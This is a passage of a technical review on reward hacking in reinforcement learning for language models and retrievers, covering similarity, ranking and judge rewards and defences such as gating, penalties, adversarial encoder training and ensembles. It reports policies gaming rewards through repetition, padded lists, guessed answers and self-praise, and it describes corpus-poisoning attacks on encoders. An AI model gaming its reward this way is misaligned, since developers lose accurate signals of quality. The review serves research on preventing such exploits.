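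They first used recall as the reward. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Recall had looked like a good choice because the most accurate method they tried, in a check on 49 critiques with human labels, used recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparer. But those critiques came from models that had not yet learned to write long lists for a reward.

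Switching to F1 fixed this for a while. With longer training, the outputs grew very long and the similarity reward rose, but the model picked the better answer less often. It had learned to repeat the same criticism. For example, if a critique makes two points and one of them matches one of the two points in the human critique, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model states the matching point two more times and the comparer counts every copy, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6. The reward was 1 for an F1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so repetition could raise it from 0 to 1.

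Wang and colleagues changed the comparer's instructions so that it checks for repetition first. With that change, and with the similarity reward paid only for correct picks, the method worked. On seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the similarity reward. (The paper gives 64.8% for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of the person in a short video, without a fixed list of words to choose from. Their metric groups emotion words with similar meanings and computes F1 over the groups. The model began to answer with long lists of emotions. Lian and colleagues explain that the metric ignores synonyms, so extra ones don't lower the score, while every additional word is another chance to match a correct label.

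F1 also encourages guessing when the extra word isn't a synonym. If a model names $n$ groups, of which $c$ are among the $m$ correct ones, F1 is $2c/(n+m)$. Adding a guess that is right with probability $p$ changes this to an average of

$$\frac{2c + 2p}{n + m + 1}$$

which is higher than before whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.68 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 34% chance of being right, even if the guess is probably wrong.

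Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty for naming more emotions than the correct answer contains. The lists became shorter, and the test score fell from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05, depending on the penalty, so the long lists had added less than one point. This is consistent with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so lets even a tiny advantage shape the policy.

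All these scores use the same metric as the reward, so they can't show how much of the rise from 62.5 before reinforcement learning was real. Results on related tasks are more informative. Scores rose on tests of basic emotions, in one case from 60.5 to 74.3, but fell slightly on all four tests of whether a speaker sounds positive or negative. Lian and colleagues say the model still named subtle emotions where one plain word would have been enough. *AffectGPT-R1*, a 2026 companion paper by Lian, Zhang and colleagues, reports the same long lists. They had also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it was limiting the score.

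### Content and wording can move apart

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for content with rewards for wording on a single task. When a language model reads a text, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second model to reconstruct the text from one such list. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them, and used DPO to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

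For the content reward, a language model answered questions about the original text using only the reconstruction, then graded the answers. Gist questions were about the main idea, and detail questions were about particular facts. The wording reward was an F1 score for names and numbers shared with the original. The table shows the results after one round of training.

| Reward | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
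|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three combined | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Training on gist improved the answers to both kinds of question, although their overlap with the reference text in names and numbers fell. Training on that overlap raised it slightly but did not change the content. A developer who tracked only the overlap would have rejected the more useful model.

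The content reward also made outputs more repetitive. Over four rounds with one pair of models, the average test score for gist and detail rose from 0.389 to 0.624, but the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. The same language model supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

A separate test on new kinds of text avoided that overlap. GPT-4.1-mini graded how well reconstructions of harmful requests conveyed what the writer wanted, and the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 over four rounds. But given one-sentence summaries of patient notes, the answering model correctly answered questions about the patient's sex 70% of the time, down from 96% and the same as it did with no text. The training questions had rarely covered such details, so the policy lost little reward by dropping them.

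### Universal translations and CLIP captions

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems years earlier. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports that training on the translation metric BLEURT lowered BLEU on all three of its main datasets. That drop doesn't prove exploitation, because the researchers found that some translations with a much higher BLEURT and a lower BLEU had better word order or covered the source more fully. But they also found pairs of translations of about equal quality whose BLEURT scores differed widely, sometimes because of a rare word.

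Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found a much clearer failure. They used minimum risk training, in which a model generates several translations of each sentence (here 12) and is trained to make the high-scoring ones more likely. When they trained an English–German model to maximise BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two almost identical hotel reviews, regardless of the English input. One of these reviews, which contains a nonsense word, had a BLEURT score of 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a".

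Yan and colleagues traced the text to the translation data, which included many hotel reviews. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT, whose training data came partly from similar sources, scored them highly. The collapse didn't occur in translation into English.

Training with another metric, BARTScore, led a German–English model to write "Mallorca!" over and over. BARTScore uses a language model's probabilities, and its recall version measures how probable the reference is given the translation. Training on that version produced universal suffixes, which are strings the model could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

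BERTScore showed little sign of being exploited in the same experiments. Training on it raised the score by only 0.7% in English–German translation, and most other metrics stayed level or improved. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a policy has little opportunity to exploit a score that hardly rises.

More recently, Zhao and colleagues checked for the same kind of collapse by measuring how often their model gave identical outputs for different inputs. The share stayed below 1% under every reward they tested. The stock definitions that Li and colleagues found may be a milder form of the problem, in which the model writes text that fits many references moderately well instead of one text that fits them all.

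Image captioning gave a more encouraging early result. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* used the image itself as the reference, so the reward needed no human captions. The resulting captions retrieved their images better than human captions did, and in a human evaluation they did better than captions from models rewarded for matching a reference caption. However, the CLIP reward damaged grammar. To address this, the researchers retrained CLIP's text encoder with artificially generated bad captions as negatives.

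### Why some of these rewards worked

Part of the difference between the successes and the failures comes from how the results were checked. Wang and colleagues discovered the excessive critiques because they also tracked benchmark accuracy, and Li and colleagues discovered the long-winded policy by asking people. The favourable results for exam explanations and Tibetan headlines rest on language-model judges, which in Li and colleagues' study gave their highest rating to a policy that people disliked. Those two successes may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker.

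Output length is a useful warning sign when a reward counts matches, as with the critiques and the emotion words. Monitoring length would not have revealed the failure of BERTScore, because the larger policy's answers became slightly shorter.

Longer training made outputs worse within single runs. The repeated critiques appeared late, and the repetition in Zhao and colleagues' reconstructions grew over several rounds. But training length can't explain why PrefBERT helped and BERTScore didn't, because Li and colleagues trained both policies for one pass over the same prompts.

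The policy, prompts and training method were the same in that comparison, so the difference must come from the scorer, which suggests that the scorer's fit to the task matters. PrefBERT learned from quality ratings and also reads both texts together, and it is unclear which of these features mattered. Running the same experiment with a scorer that reads both texts together but is trained only to judge whether they mean the same thing would help to separate the two.

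How well a similarity reward fits a task also depends on how much the reference determines what a good answer looks like. BERTScore did no visible harm in translation, where a good output has to say what the reference says, but it failed on open-ended questions, where a good answer may share little with the reference. Whole-text similarity allows more freedom in wording, which probably helps explain why it did better on headlines than on translation.

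## Designing rewards that are harder to exploit

Developers can make a reward harder to exploit by changing what it measures. They can replace similarity with rank, combine several measurements, penalize known bad behaviors, or check whether the retrieved text leads to a correct answer. Each change removes some exploits and leaves others, and most weaken the training signal or require more labels or computation.

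### The argument for ranking rewards

Users need relevant results near the top, and rank measures how near the top they are. A phrase that raises a query's similarity to every candidate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't increase the reward. A policy trained on rank should therefore learn to retrieve relevant documents.

Rewarding rank instead of similarity helps when the policy writes queries, because a query that raises its similarity to every document equally doesn't change their order. In GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues found that recall fell with a similarity reward and rose with a ranking reward. This protection doesn't extend to policies that write documents, because a more generic document can rise in the results for many queries at once.

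A ranking reward depends on relevance labels, which miss some relevant passages and can mark useless ones as relevant because they happen to contain the right string.

The reward also inherits the ranker's biases, so if the ranker favours text that repeats the query, repetition raises a document's rank. Mordo and colleagues' agent kept winning first place even when its documents were no more relevant than its opponents'. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rewriter trained on a fixed retriever's rankings can't make up for distinctions the retriever can't make.

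Comparing good results with bad ones doesn't solve this either. Wen and colleagues used such a comparison at TikTok, and their policy still raised its reward by hedging. Ranking rewards therefore work well against score inflation in query writing, but they don't guarantee relevance.

### How much each rank should be worth

Developers also have to decide how reward should depend on rank. GRAPE's reward falls by the same amount with every place lost. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) uses a piecewise reward that falls from 2 to 1 over the first ten ranks and from 1 to 0 over ranks 11 to 100. The table shows the GRPO advantages for four hypothetical rewrites under these two rewards and nDCG@10.

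| Rank of the target | Linear reward | Piecewise reward | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.31 |
| 2 | +0.58 | +0.57 | +0.27 |
| 3 | +0.57 | +0.44 | −0.09 |
| 500 | −1.73 | −1.72 | −1.49 |

The linear reward barely distinguishes first place from third when one rewrite does very badly. nDCG@10 separates the top ranks clearly but gives rank 11 and rank 500 the same reward of 0. The piecewise reward is a compromise between the two.

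Zhang and colleagues argue that ranks also give a more stable signal than similarities, because similarities can bunch together, and GRPO then amplifies the tiny differences between them. But they prove that shifting or rescaling a reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Under their linear reward, four rewrites that place the target at ranks 5,001 to 5,004 therefore get the same advantages as four that place it at ranks 1 to 4. In a collection of almost 30,000 photographs, the differences among ranks 5,001 to 5,004 are probably noise.

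### Sparsity

A reward that only checks whether the right passage reached the top results is hard to inflate, but it often gives every output in a group the same score. If each of $G$ rewrites succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that GRPO learns nothing from the group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight rewrites with a 10% chance of success each, this is 43%.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* measured how often different rewards varied within a group, using a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter on Natural Questions. Before training, a yes-or-no reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, a reward with several steps, borrowed from DeepRetrieval, within 17.5%, and a graded retrieval reward within 41.4%. The rewriter learned almost nothing from the yes-or-no reward. Its Recall@3 after training was 67.96%, compared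 with 67.90% for rewrites from a prompted model.

The paper focuses mainly on hard questions, where every rewrite fails, but it reports that this happened in only 18.34% of groups. If both measurements describe similar groups, every rewrite succeeded in about three quarters of them. Most of the missing signal would then come from easy questions, where grading the top results more finely helps more than giving credit for lower ranks.

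More signal isn't always better, as the similarity reward in GRAPE showed.

### Choosing the negatives

A reward that contrasts good and bad results depends on which bad results it includes. Random ones are easy to beat, and these comparisons could dominate the reward, so Wen and colleagues gave random videos little weight.

*GRACE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce embeddings. Its hard negatives are texts that match queries from other training examples but have a misleadingly high similarity to the current query. These negatives discourage vague wording that fits a whole topic, but they are also more likely to be relevant texts that were never labeled as relevant. The policy then loses reward for matching them.

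Another problem with dividing by the score of the negatives is that a rewrite can earn a high reward by matching nothing. In the earlier example of Wen and colleagues' reward, average relevance was 0.40 for clicked videos, 0.30 for ignored ones and 0.03 for random ones, which gave a reward of 1.38. A worse rewrite that lowered the averages for clicked and ignored videos to 0.10 and 0.05 would raise the reward to 1.69.

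Wen and colleagues partly guarded against this by raising the clicked videos' average to the power of 1.1. Without that exponent, average relevance in their tests was 0.71% lower. The exponent reduces the incentive to match nothing but, as the example shows, doesn't remove it.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Developers often want a query to retrieve well, stay faithful to the user's question and be readable. If they add up separate scores for these qualities, a policy can give up one to gain more of another. *Expert-Guided Rubrics* multiplies them instead:

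$$R_{\text{retrieval}} = g \cdot \gamma_{\text{faith}} \cdot \gamma_{\text{form}}$$

The retrieval score $g$ runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when more of the retrieved passages contain an accepted answer and when they rank higher. The other two factors are gates, which can only reduce the reward. The faithfulness gate is

$$\gamma_{\text{faith}} = 0.4 + 0.6\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{0.8}\right)$$

where $m$ averages the share of the question's content words that the rewrite keeps and the share of its names, numbers and dates. Dividing by 0.8 leaves some room for rewording. The form gate falls from 1 to as low as 0.5 for faults such as run-together words, chatter or several lines of text.

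Suppose a user asks "Who wrote the novel Middlemarch?" and the search returns three passages. The table compares the product with a weighted sum of retrieval (0.8), faithfulness (0.1), and form (0.1). The retrieval scores are invented, and all four rewrites have perfect form.

| Rewrite | Retrieval | Faithfulness | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| author of the novel Middlemarch | 0.77 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
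| George Eliot | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| characters in the novel Middlemarch | 0.00 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| George Eliot, author of the novel Middlemarch | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bare answer "George Eliot" gets a higher weighted sum than the faithful rewrite, although the passages it retrieves may be about her other novels. Dropping the question lowers the sum by a fixed 0.1, which better retrieval more than offsets. If the two scores are multiplied instead, dropping the question lowers the reward by 60% of the retrieval score. A larger weight on faithfulness would correct the order of these two rewrites in the sum, but it would also raise the reward for the rewrite about characters, which retrieves no answer.

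Multiplying the retrieval score by the gate doesn't fully prevent the policy from trading faithfulness for retrieval. The gate never falls below 0.4, so an unfaithful rewrite still earns a higher reward than a faithful one if its retrieval score is more than 2.5 times as high. On a hard question, the faithful rewrite might find just one passage with the answer, at rank 2, and score only 0.30, while "George Eliot" would still score 0.40. Removing the floor would prevent this, but then every rewrite that failed the check would earn 0, and the policy couldn't learn which of them retrieved better.

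The gates completely miss the exploit in the last row. They check only which words a rewrite keeps, so a policy can insert a guessed answer without penalty. They also give the maximum score to an exact copy of the question.

Copying may explain why the rewriter trained with this reward on the top three passages did almost no better than the original questions. Its Recall@3 was 71.94%, compared with 71.91% for the original questions, and its mean reciprocal rank was identical to four decimal places. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites were copies. Despite the reward's two safeguards, a policy trained on the top ten passages did worse than the original questions, with a Recall@10 of 81.96% against 83.32% and a Recall@3 of 68.98% against 71.91%.

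Results improved when the paper added a score from a language model, which judged each rewrite's intent, named entities, specificity and form. The criteria came from expert grades for 100 rewrites. Recall@3 rose to between 73.6% and 74.0%, and two language models not used in training gave slightly higher scores to answers based on the retrieved passages. However, the paper combines this score with the gated reward in a weighted sum, so a rewrite that retrieves nothing can still earn a reward of up to 0.45 at the largest weight tested. Every run used the gates, so the argument for multiplying is based on arithmetic and wasn't tested by experiment.

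Adding a reward term for a requirement is less risky when the policy can meet the requirement without losing reward elsewhere. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* adds a penalty for extra text around the query, and leaving that text out shouldn't harm retrieval. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting* is stricter and gives badly formatted outputs no reward. Small models initially produce mostly invalid outputs, so they have to learn the format from examples first.

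### Penalties as patches

Developers add most penalties for length, repetition and copying after they notice an unwanted behaviour, then train the model again. Wen and colleagues added their length penalty this way, as Wang and colleagues did with SAGE's penalty for copying the question. Such rules are easy to write and often effective, but they penalise a visible symptom, and a policy can often avoid them with a small change.

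Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used embedding similarity as a penalty. They wanted a model to reason about medical exam questions before answering, so their reward subtracted points if the reasoning section's embedding was close to those of phrases such as "the correct answer is", or if too much text came before that section.

With the penalties, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's responses that broke these rules fell from 23% to 5% on familiar questions and from 45% to 20% on a different test. For Llama 3.2-3B, the share fell from 11% to 6% on familiar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on the other test. The penalties and the evaluation used the same detector, so some of the improvement may come from wording that the detector misses. A policy could state the answer immediately, then add enough medical text to move the embedding away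 from the listed phrases.

Some exploits have a more reliable fix. An agent rewarded for retrieving evidence might write the evidence itself. *SEEDS* (2026) prevents this by computing the reward only from text that the search environment inserted, so developers don't have to anticipate what fake evidence would look like.

For other exploits, developers need to know which ones a policy is likely to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a judge built to accept any answer that lacks the required box. One policy began exploiting this at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Another policy, which the researchers had not seeded with the behaviour, produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned the exploit.

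Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge's scores. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 and self-praise around step 478.

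Early in training, the favoured words had been slightly more common in successful answers, while self-praise had been less common. Across the six runs, features that accompanied good answers tended to become exploits sooner. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests watching first for habits that good outputs already have, such as restating the question. Training with the planted self-praise bonus also lowered the score on an independent instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without a bonus raised it to 33.3.

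### Rewarding the final answer

For search agents, which run several searches before answering a question, developers can reward the final answer instead of the search results. Retrieving a passage that happens to contain the right string then earns no reward unless the agent also answers correctly. But an agent can ignore the search results and answer from memory, and *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether it did. Final-answer rewards are also sparse. If every attempt at a question fails, an attempt that found half the evidence gets the same reward as one that found none.

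Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested whether extra rewards for retrieval help. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 14,000 generated questions for which they knew every passage needed to find the answer. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. In one search, the agent found that Naratheinkha was that monarch and that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was the father. A string check would give this search full credit for containing the word "Pagan", while a reward for the share of required facts found gives it two thirds.

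With only the final-answer reward, the agent's F1 score averaged 51.25 over seven question-answering benchmarks. Adding the share of required facts to the total reward raised the average to 52.64. When Huang and colleagues instead credited the tokens of the query that had found new evidence, the average rose to 54.34. With the string check credited in the same way, the average was 53.51.

The agent earned nothing for finding the same evidence again, so it couldn't collect rewards by repeating a search. On 1,200 separate questions, the share of required facts it found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while the number of searches rose only from 2.45 to 2.55 per question. For any given amount of evidence, the answers were about as good as before, so the reward seems to have taught the agent to find more evidence but not to use it better.

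Sparsity explains only part of this gain. The average fell by 2.27 points when Huang and colleagues gave retrieval credit only in groups where all the answers had received the same reward, and by 0.32 points when they gave it only in the other groups. Retrieval credit was therefore useful even where the final answer already provided a signal, although both tests also reduced the total amount of credit.

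The results don't show whether retrieval rewards generally help. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues that found only limited gains. Huang and colleagues also used the seven benchmarks to make decisions during development, so their scores may be somewhat inflated. The largest gain required a list of every supporting passage, which few real collections have.

Several methods try to keep retrieval credit from replacing a correct answer. *SIGHT* (2026) pays 0.2 for evidence containing the right answer only if the agent's own answer earns nothing. It also adds 0.1 whenever the agent searches, which may encourage needless searches. *InfoAgent* (2025) adds a bonus for finding the relevant entities and limits the total to 1, so that only a correct answer can earn the maximum. (Its formula prints "max" where the explanation requires "min".)

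*Harness-1* (2026) separates the evidence an agent finds from the evidence it selects for its final output, and penalises the agent for finding the answer but leaving it out. This addresses a weakness of plain recall rewards, which let an agent collect documents without deciding which ones matter.

A reward can also test whether the evidence is enough to answer the question. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a method called R-Search gives the evidence to a model and rewards the accuracy of its answer. This measures usefulness better than string matching or similarity. *MemRetriever* (2026) reports that similarity rewards can't distinguish passages that contain the needed facts from passages that are only on the same subject. But the model may be able to answer correctly without the evidence, and every check requires another model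 call.

Search-G1 accounts for answers that come from the agent's memory by estimating whether the agent could have answered without searching and how much its answer depends on the retrieved text. Both estimates can become outdated as the agent changes during training, so the method has to keep updating them.

### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no short answer to check, so developers use a language model to judge the output, often with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. A judge can detect a contradiction or an irrelevant paragraph that an embedding may miss, but it also has biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved prompts using a judge's scores and learned to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it,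 but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better judge solves the problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit, and measured how many, weighted by importance, all three rejected.

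| Training judge | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures probably understate the errors, because they include only items that all three models rejected. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, of similar kinds. The errors often came from accepting an answer that contained only one of two things an item required. About a fifth came from accepting text on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. Dense retrievers often make the same mistake, so replacing an encoder with a judge doesn't entirely remove it.

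On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end. A stronger judge costs considerably more to run, but here it protected against the decline.

The strong judge didn't protect against gaps in the rubric. After medical training with this judge, the three outside models preferred the trained policy's answer for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

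Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. So the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Recall-based similarity rewards have the same weakness.

The evidence that the policy trained with the strong judge became worse overall is weaker. Its HealthBench score rose, but HealthBench also bases most of the score on what an answer includes. Language models gave the unfavourable ratings, and no people compared the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors and unwanted content, but they haven't tested whether that would stop the decline in accuracy.

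## Stronger encoders, limited optimisation and monitoring

Developers can also defend the existing reward by making the encoder harder to fool, comparing several encoders, limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, or watching for exploitation during training. Researchers have tested most of these defences on reward models or language-model judges, so how well they would work for similarity and ranking rewards is partly a guess.

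### Training an encoder on passages that fool it

In adversarial training, a program attacks the encoder by generating irrelevant passages that the encoder scores highly. It adds these passages to the negatives for another round of contrastive training, which teaches the encoder to score them, and ideally similar passages, lower.

This takes thousands of adversarial passages, and making them used to be slow. Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, sped up the attack by changing a document's token vectors directly instead of trying out replacement words. For each document they trained a small network to alter the vectors, and another network turned the altered vectors back into words. The small network minimises

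$$L = L_{\text{distance}} - \min(L_{\text{words}},\ 5)$$

where $L_{\text{distance}}$ is the squared distance between the altered vectors and the originals, and $L_{\text{words}}$ grows as the words become less like the original ones. The result is a text with different words and nearly the same embedding. The cap of 5 keeps the second term from dominating. A passage took about two minutes, roughly a quarter of the time that the fastest word-replacement attack needed.

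In a preliminary experiment, they made 7,000 such passages and fine-tuned the retriever SimLM with them as negatives. The attack's success rate fell on all six test datasets, by a relative 7.9% on average, and retrieval didn't suffer (average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002). But the encoder became only slightly more robust, since an attack that succeeded 98% of the time would still succeed about 90% of the time after an average drop. They tested only the attack that had produced the training passages.

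Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tried a wider range of attacks. During training, they added a penalty whenever a manipulated text $\tilde d$ outscored its original $d$:

$$w \cdot \max\left(0,\ s(q,\tilde d) - s(q,d)\right)^2$$

Here $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. For inserted queries, the penalty instead applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores the relevant passage. The table compares ordinary models with models hardened against several attacks at once. Inserting a sentence counts as a success if it raises the score at all, while the other attacks must rank an irrelevant passage first.

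| Measure | Retriever, ordinary | Retriever, hardened | Reranker, ordinary | Reranker, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of inserting the query | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| Success of inserting an unrelated sentence | 31.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Success of gradient-guided word swaps | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Average steps the swaps needed | 16 | 24 | 62 | 151 |
| Average nDCG@10 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 62.4 |

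Hardening protected well against insertions but only slowed the word swaps. Protection also transferred poorly between attacks. A retriever trained only on gradient-guided swaps still ranked first 3.7% of the passages that had a query inserted, and training only on insertions left a retriever as easy to fool with swaps as before. An encoder hardened only against gibberish would therefore still reward a policy for restating the question.

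Tamber and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust only because the attack was weak. This may explain why studies disagree about newer encoders. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found that retrievers built on language models resisted poisoning better than older ones, and that larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a stronger search and found Qwen3-Embedding about as vulnerable as the average older encoder. A policy that gets a score for hundreds of thousands of outputs is closer to the stronger attacker than the weaker one.

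Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found that high average similarity between the embeddings of random texts was the clearest sign that an encoder would be sensitive to typos and other surface changes. But training an encoder to spread its embeddings out didn't consistently make it more robust. Average similarity is therefore useful for choosing an encoder but apparently less useful as a training target.

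### Does robustness cost accuracy?

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off that the studies above didn't find. Of the training methods compared, adversarial training produced the most robust retrievers, but they did poorly on ordinary searches. However, Liu and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant, so adversarial examples replaced a quarter or half of the ordinary ones. Tamber and colleagues kept all the ordinary data and tuned the strength of the penalty on separate examples. At least part of the trade-off may therefore come from losing ordinary data. Liu and colleagues' remedy adjusts the balance between robustness and accuracy at every training step, and it came close to the best combinations of the two that they observed. Their models were small, with at most 87 million parameters.

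Results are less encouraging when the adversarial passages are fluent and false. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, had a language model rewrite correct documents to contain errors, then trained a retriever to rank the rewrites below the originals. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 10.1% to 7.2%, and Recall@5 rose from 0.259 to 0.319. With 5% poisoned, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. That increase may be a single query, because some conditions had as few as 33 queries open to attack, and 2 and 3 successes out of 33 would give these rates. On a medical collection, the training made little difference. An encoder cannot check facts, so it may learn to recognise the style of the rewrites instead of their errors.

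*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP's text encoder made text-to-image retrieval more robust. It didn't study changes to whole tokens, because they often alter a sentence's meaning. It therefore didn't test phrases such as "atmosphere and mood", which inflated the scores in GRAPE.

The best evidence that a hardened scorer helps during training comes from reward models. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with an ordinary reward model and with hardened ones. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained with the hardened models in about 46% of comparisons and the other policies in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The preferred policies had also moved less from their starting point. The most strongly hardened reward model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences on held-out data, yet training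 with it produced a better policy. Robustness therefore seems to matter separately from accuracy at predicting preferences. The advantage is modest, and Tamber and colleagues did not repeat the test with an encoder as the reward.

### Combining several encoders

A developer can score outputs with several encoders instead of improving one. The reward can be the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, such as a multiple of the variance. The scores need a common scale first, because unrelated texts score much higher under some encoders than under others. Without rescaling, the lowest score would nearly always come from the same encoder.

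In this hypothetical example, 0 is the average score of unrelated texts under each encoder, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Output | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Text that fools encoder A | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −1.70 |
| Question restated | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.40 |

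Averaging the scores ranks the text that exploits encoder A slightly above the good answer, because one extreme score outweighs two low ones. Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement ranks it below the good answer. Neither method helps with the restated question, which all three encoders score too high. Taking the minimum also reduces the reward for a good answer if even one encoder scores it too low.

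Researchers have studied combining several scorers mainly with reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that a group of reward models was almost always better than one. When a program picked the best of many sampled answers, using the group's lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models prevented any visible decline in quality. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

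*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) explains why such groups don't solve the problem. The reward models shared some errors, and the policy exploited them. Models that differed in pretraining worked better together than models that differed only in fine-tuning. Similarly, different pretraining stopped Song and colleagues' collisions more reliably than a different random seed did.

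A little algebra shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of $n$ encoders makes errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average error is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging the scores of four encoders halves the standard deviation of the error if their errors are independent and equally large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four encoders reduce it by only 21%, and no number of encoders can reduce it by more than 29%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for policies trained on a group of $n$ reward models. If the models are unbiased, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models share a bias, training converges on a policy that fits that bias.

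Correlations measured on ordinary text may also understate how often scorers err together, because training pushes a policy towards exactly the texts that several scorers overrate. For this reason, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyses when averaging helps, doesn't treat covariance as a complete model of adversarial optimisation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, such as several small scoring heads on one shared network, but these probably increase the correlation. The saving is hardly worth it for encoders, since small ones already need little compute.

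### Which exploits would a second encoder catch?

A second encoder should catch most gibberish, since passages optimised against one encoder rarely work on another. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found that this also holds for newer retrievers. In the continuous-space study, Li, Lupart and colleagues optimised more fluent passages against SimLM and tested them on four other rankers. These passages transferred better than the usual gibberish on most datasets. They worked better against SimLM's reranker and ColBERTv2, a retriever that compares texts token by token, than against Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever.

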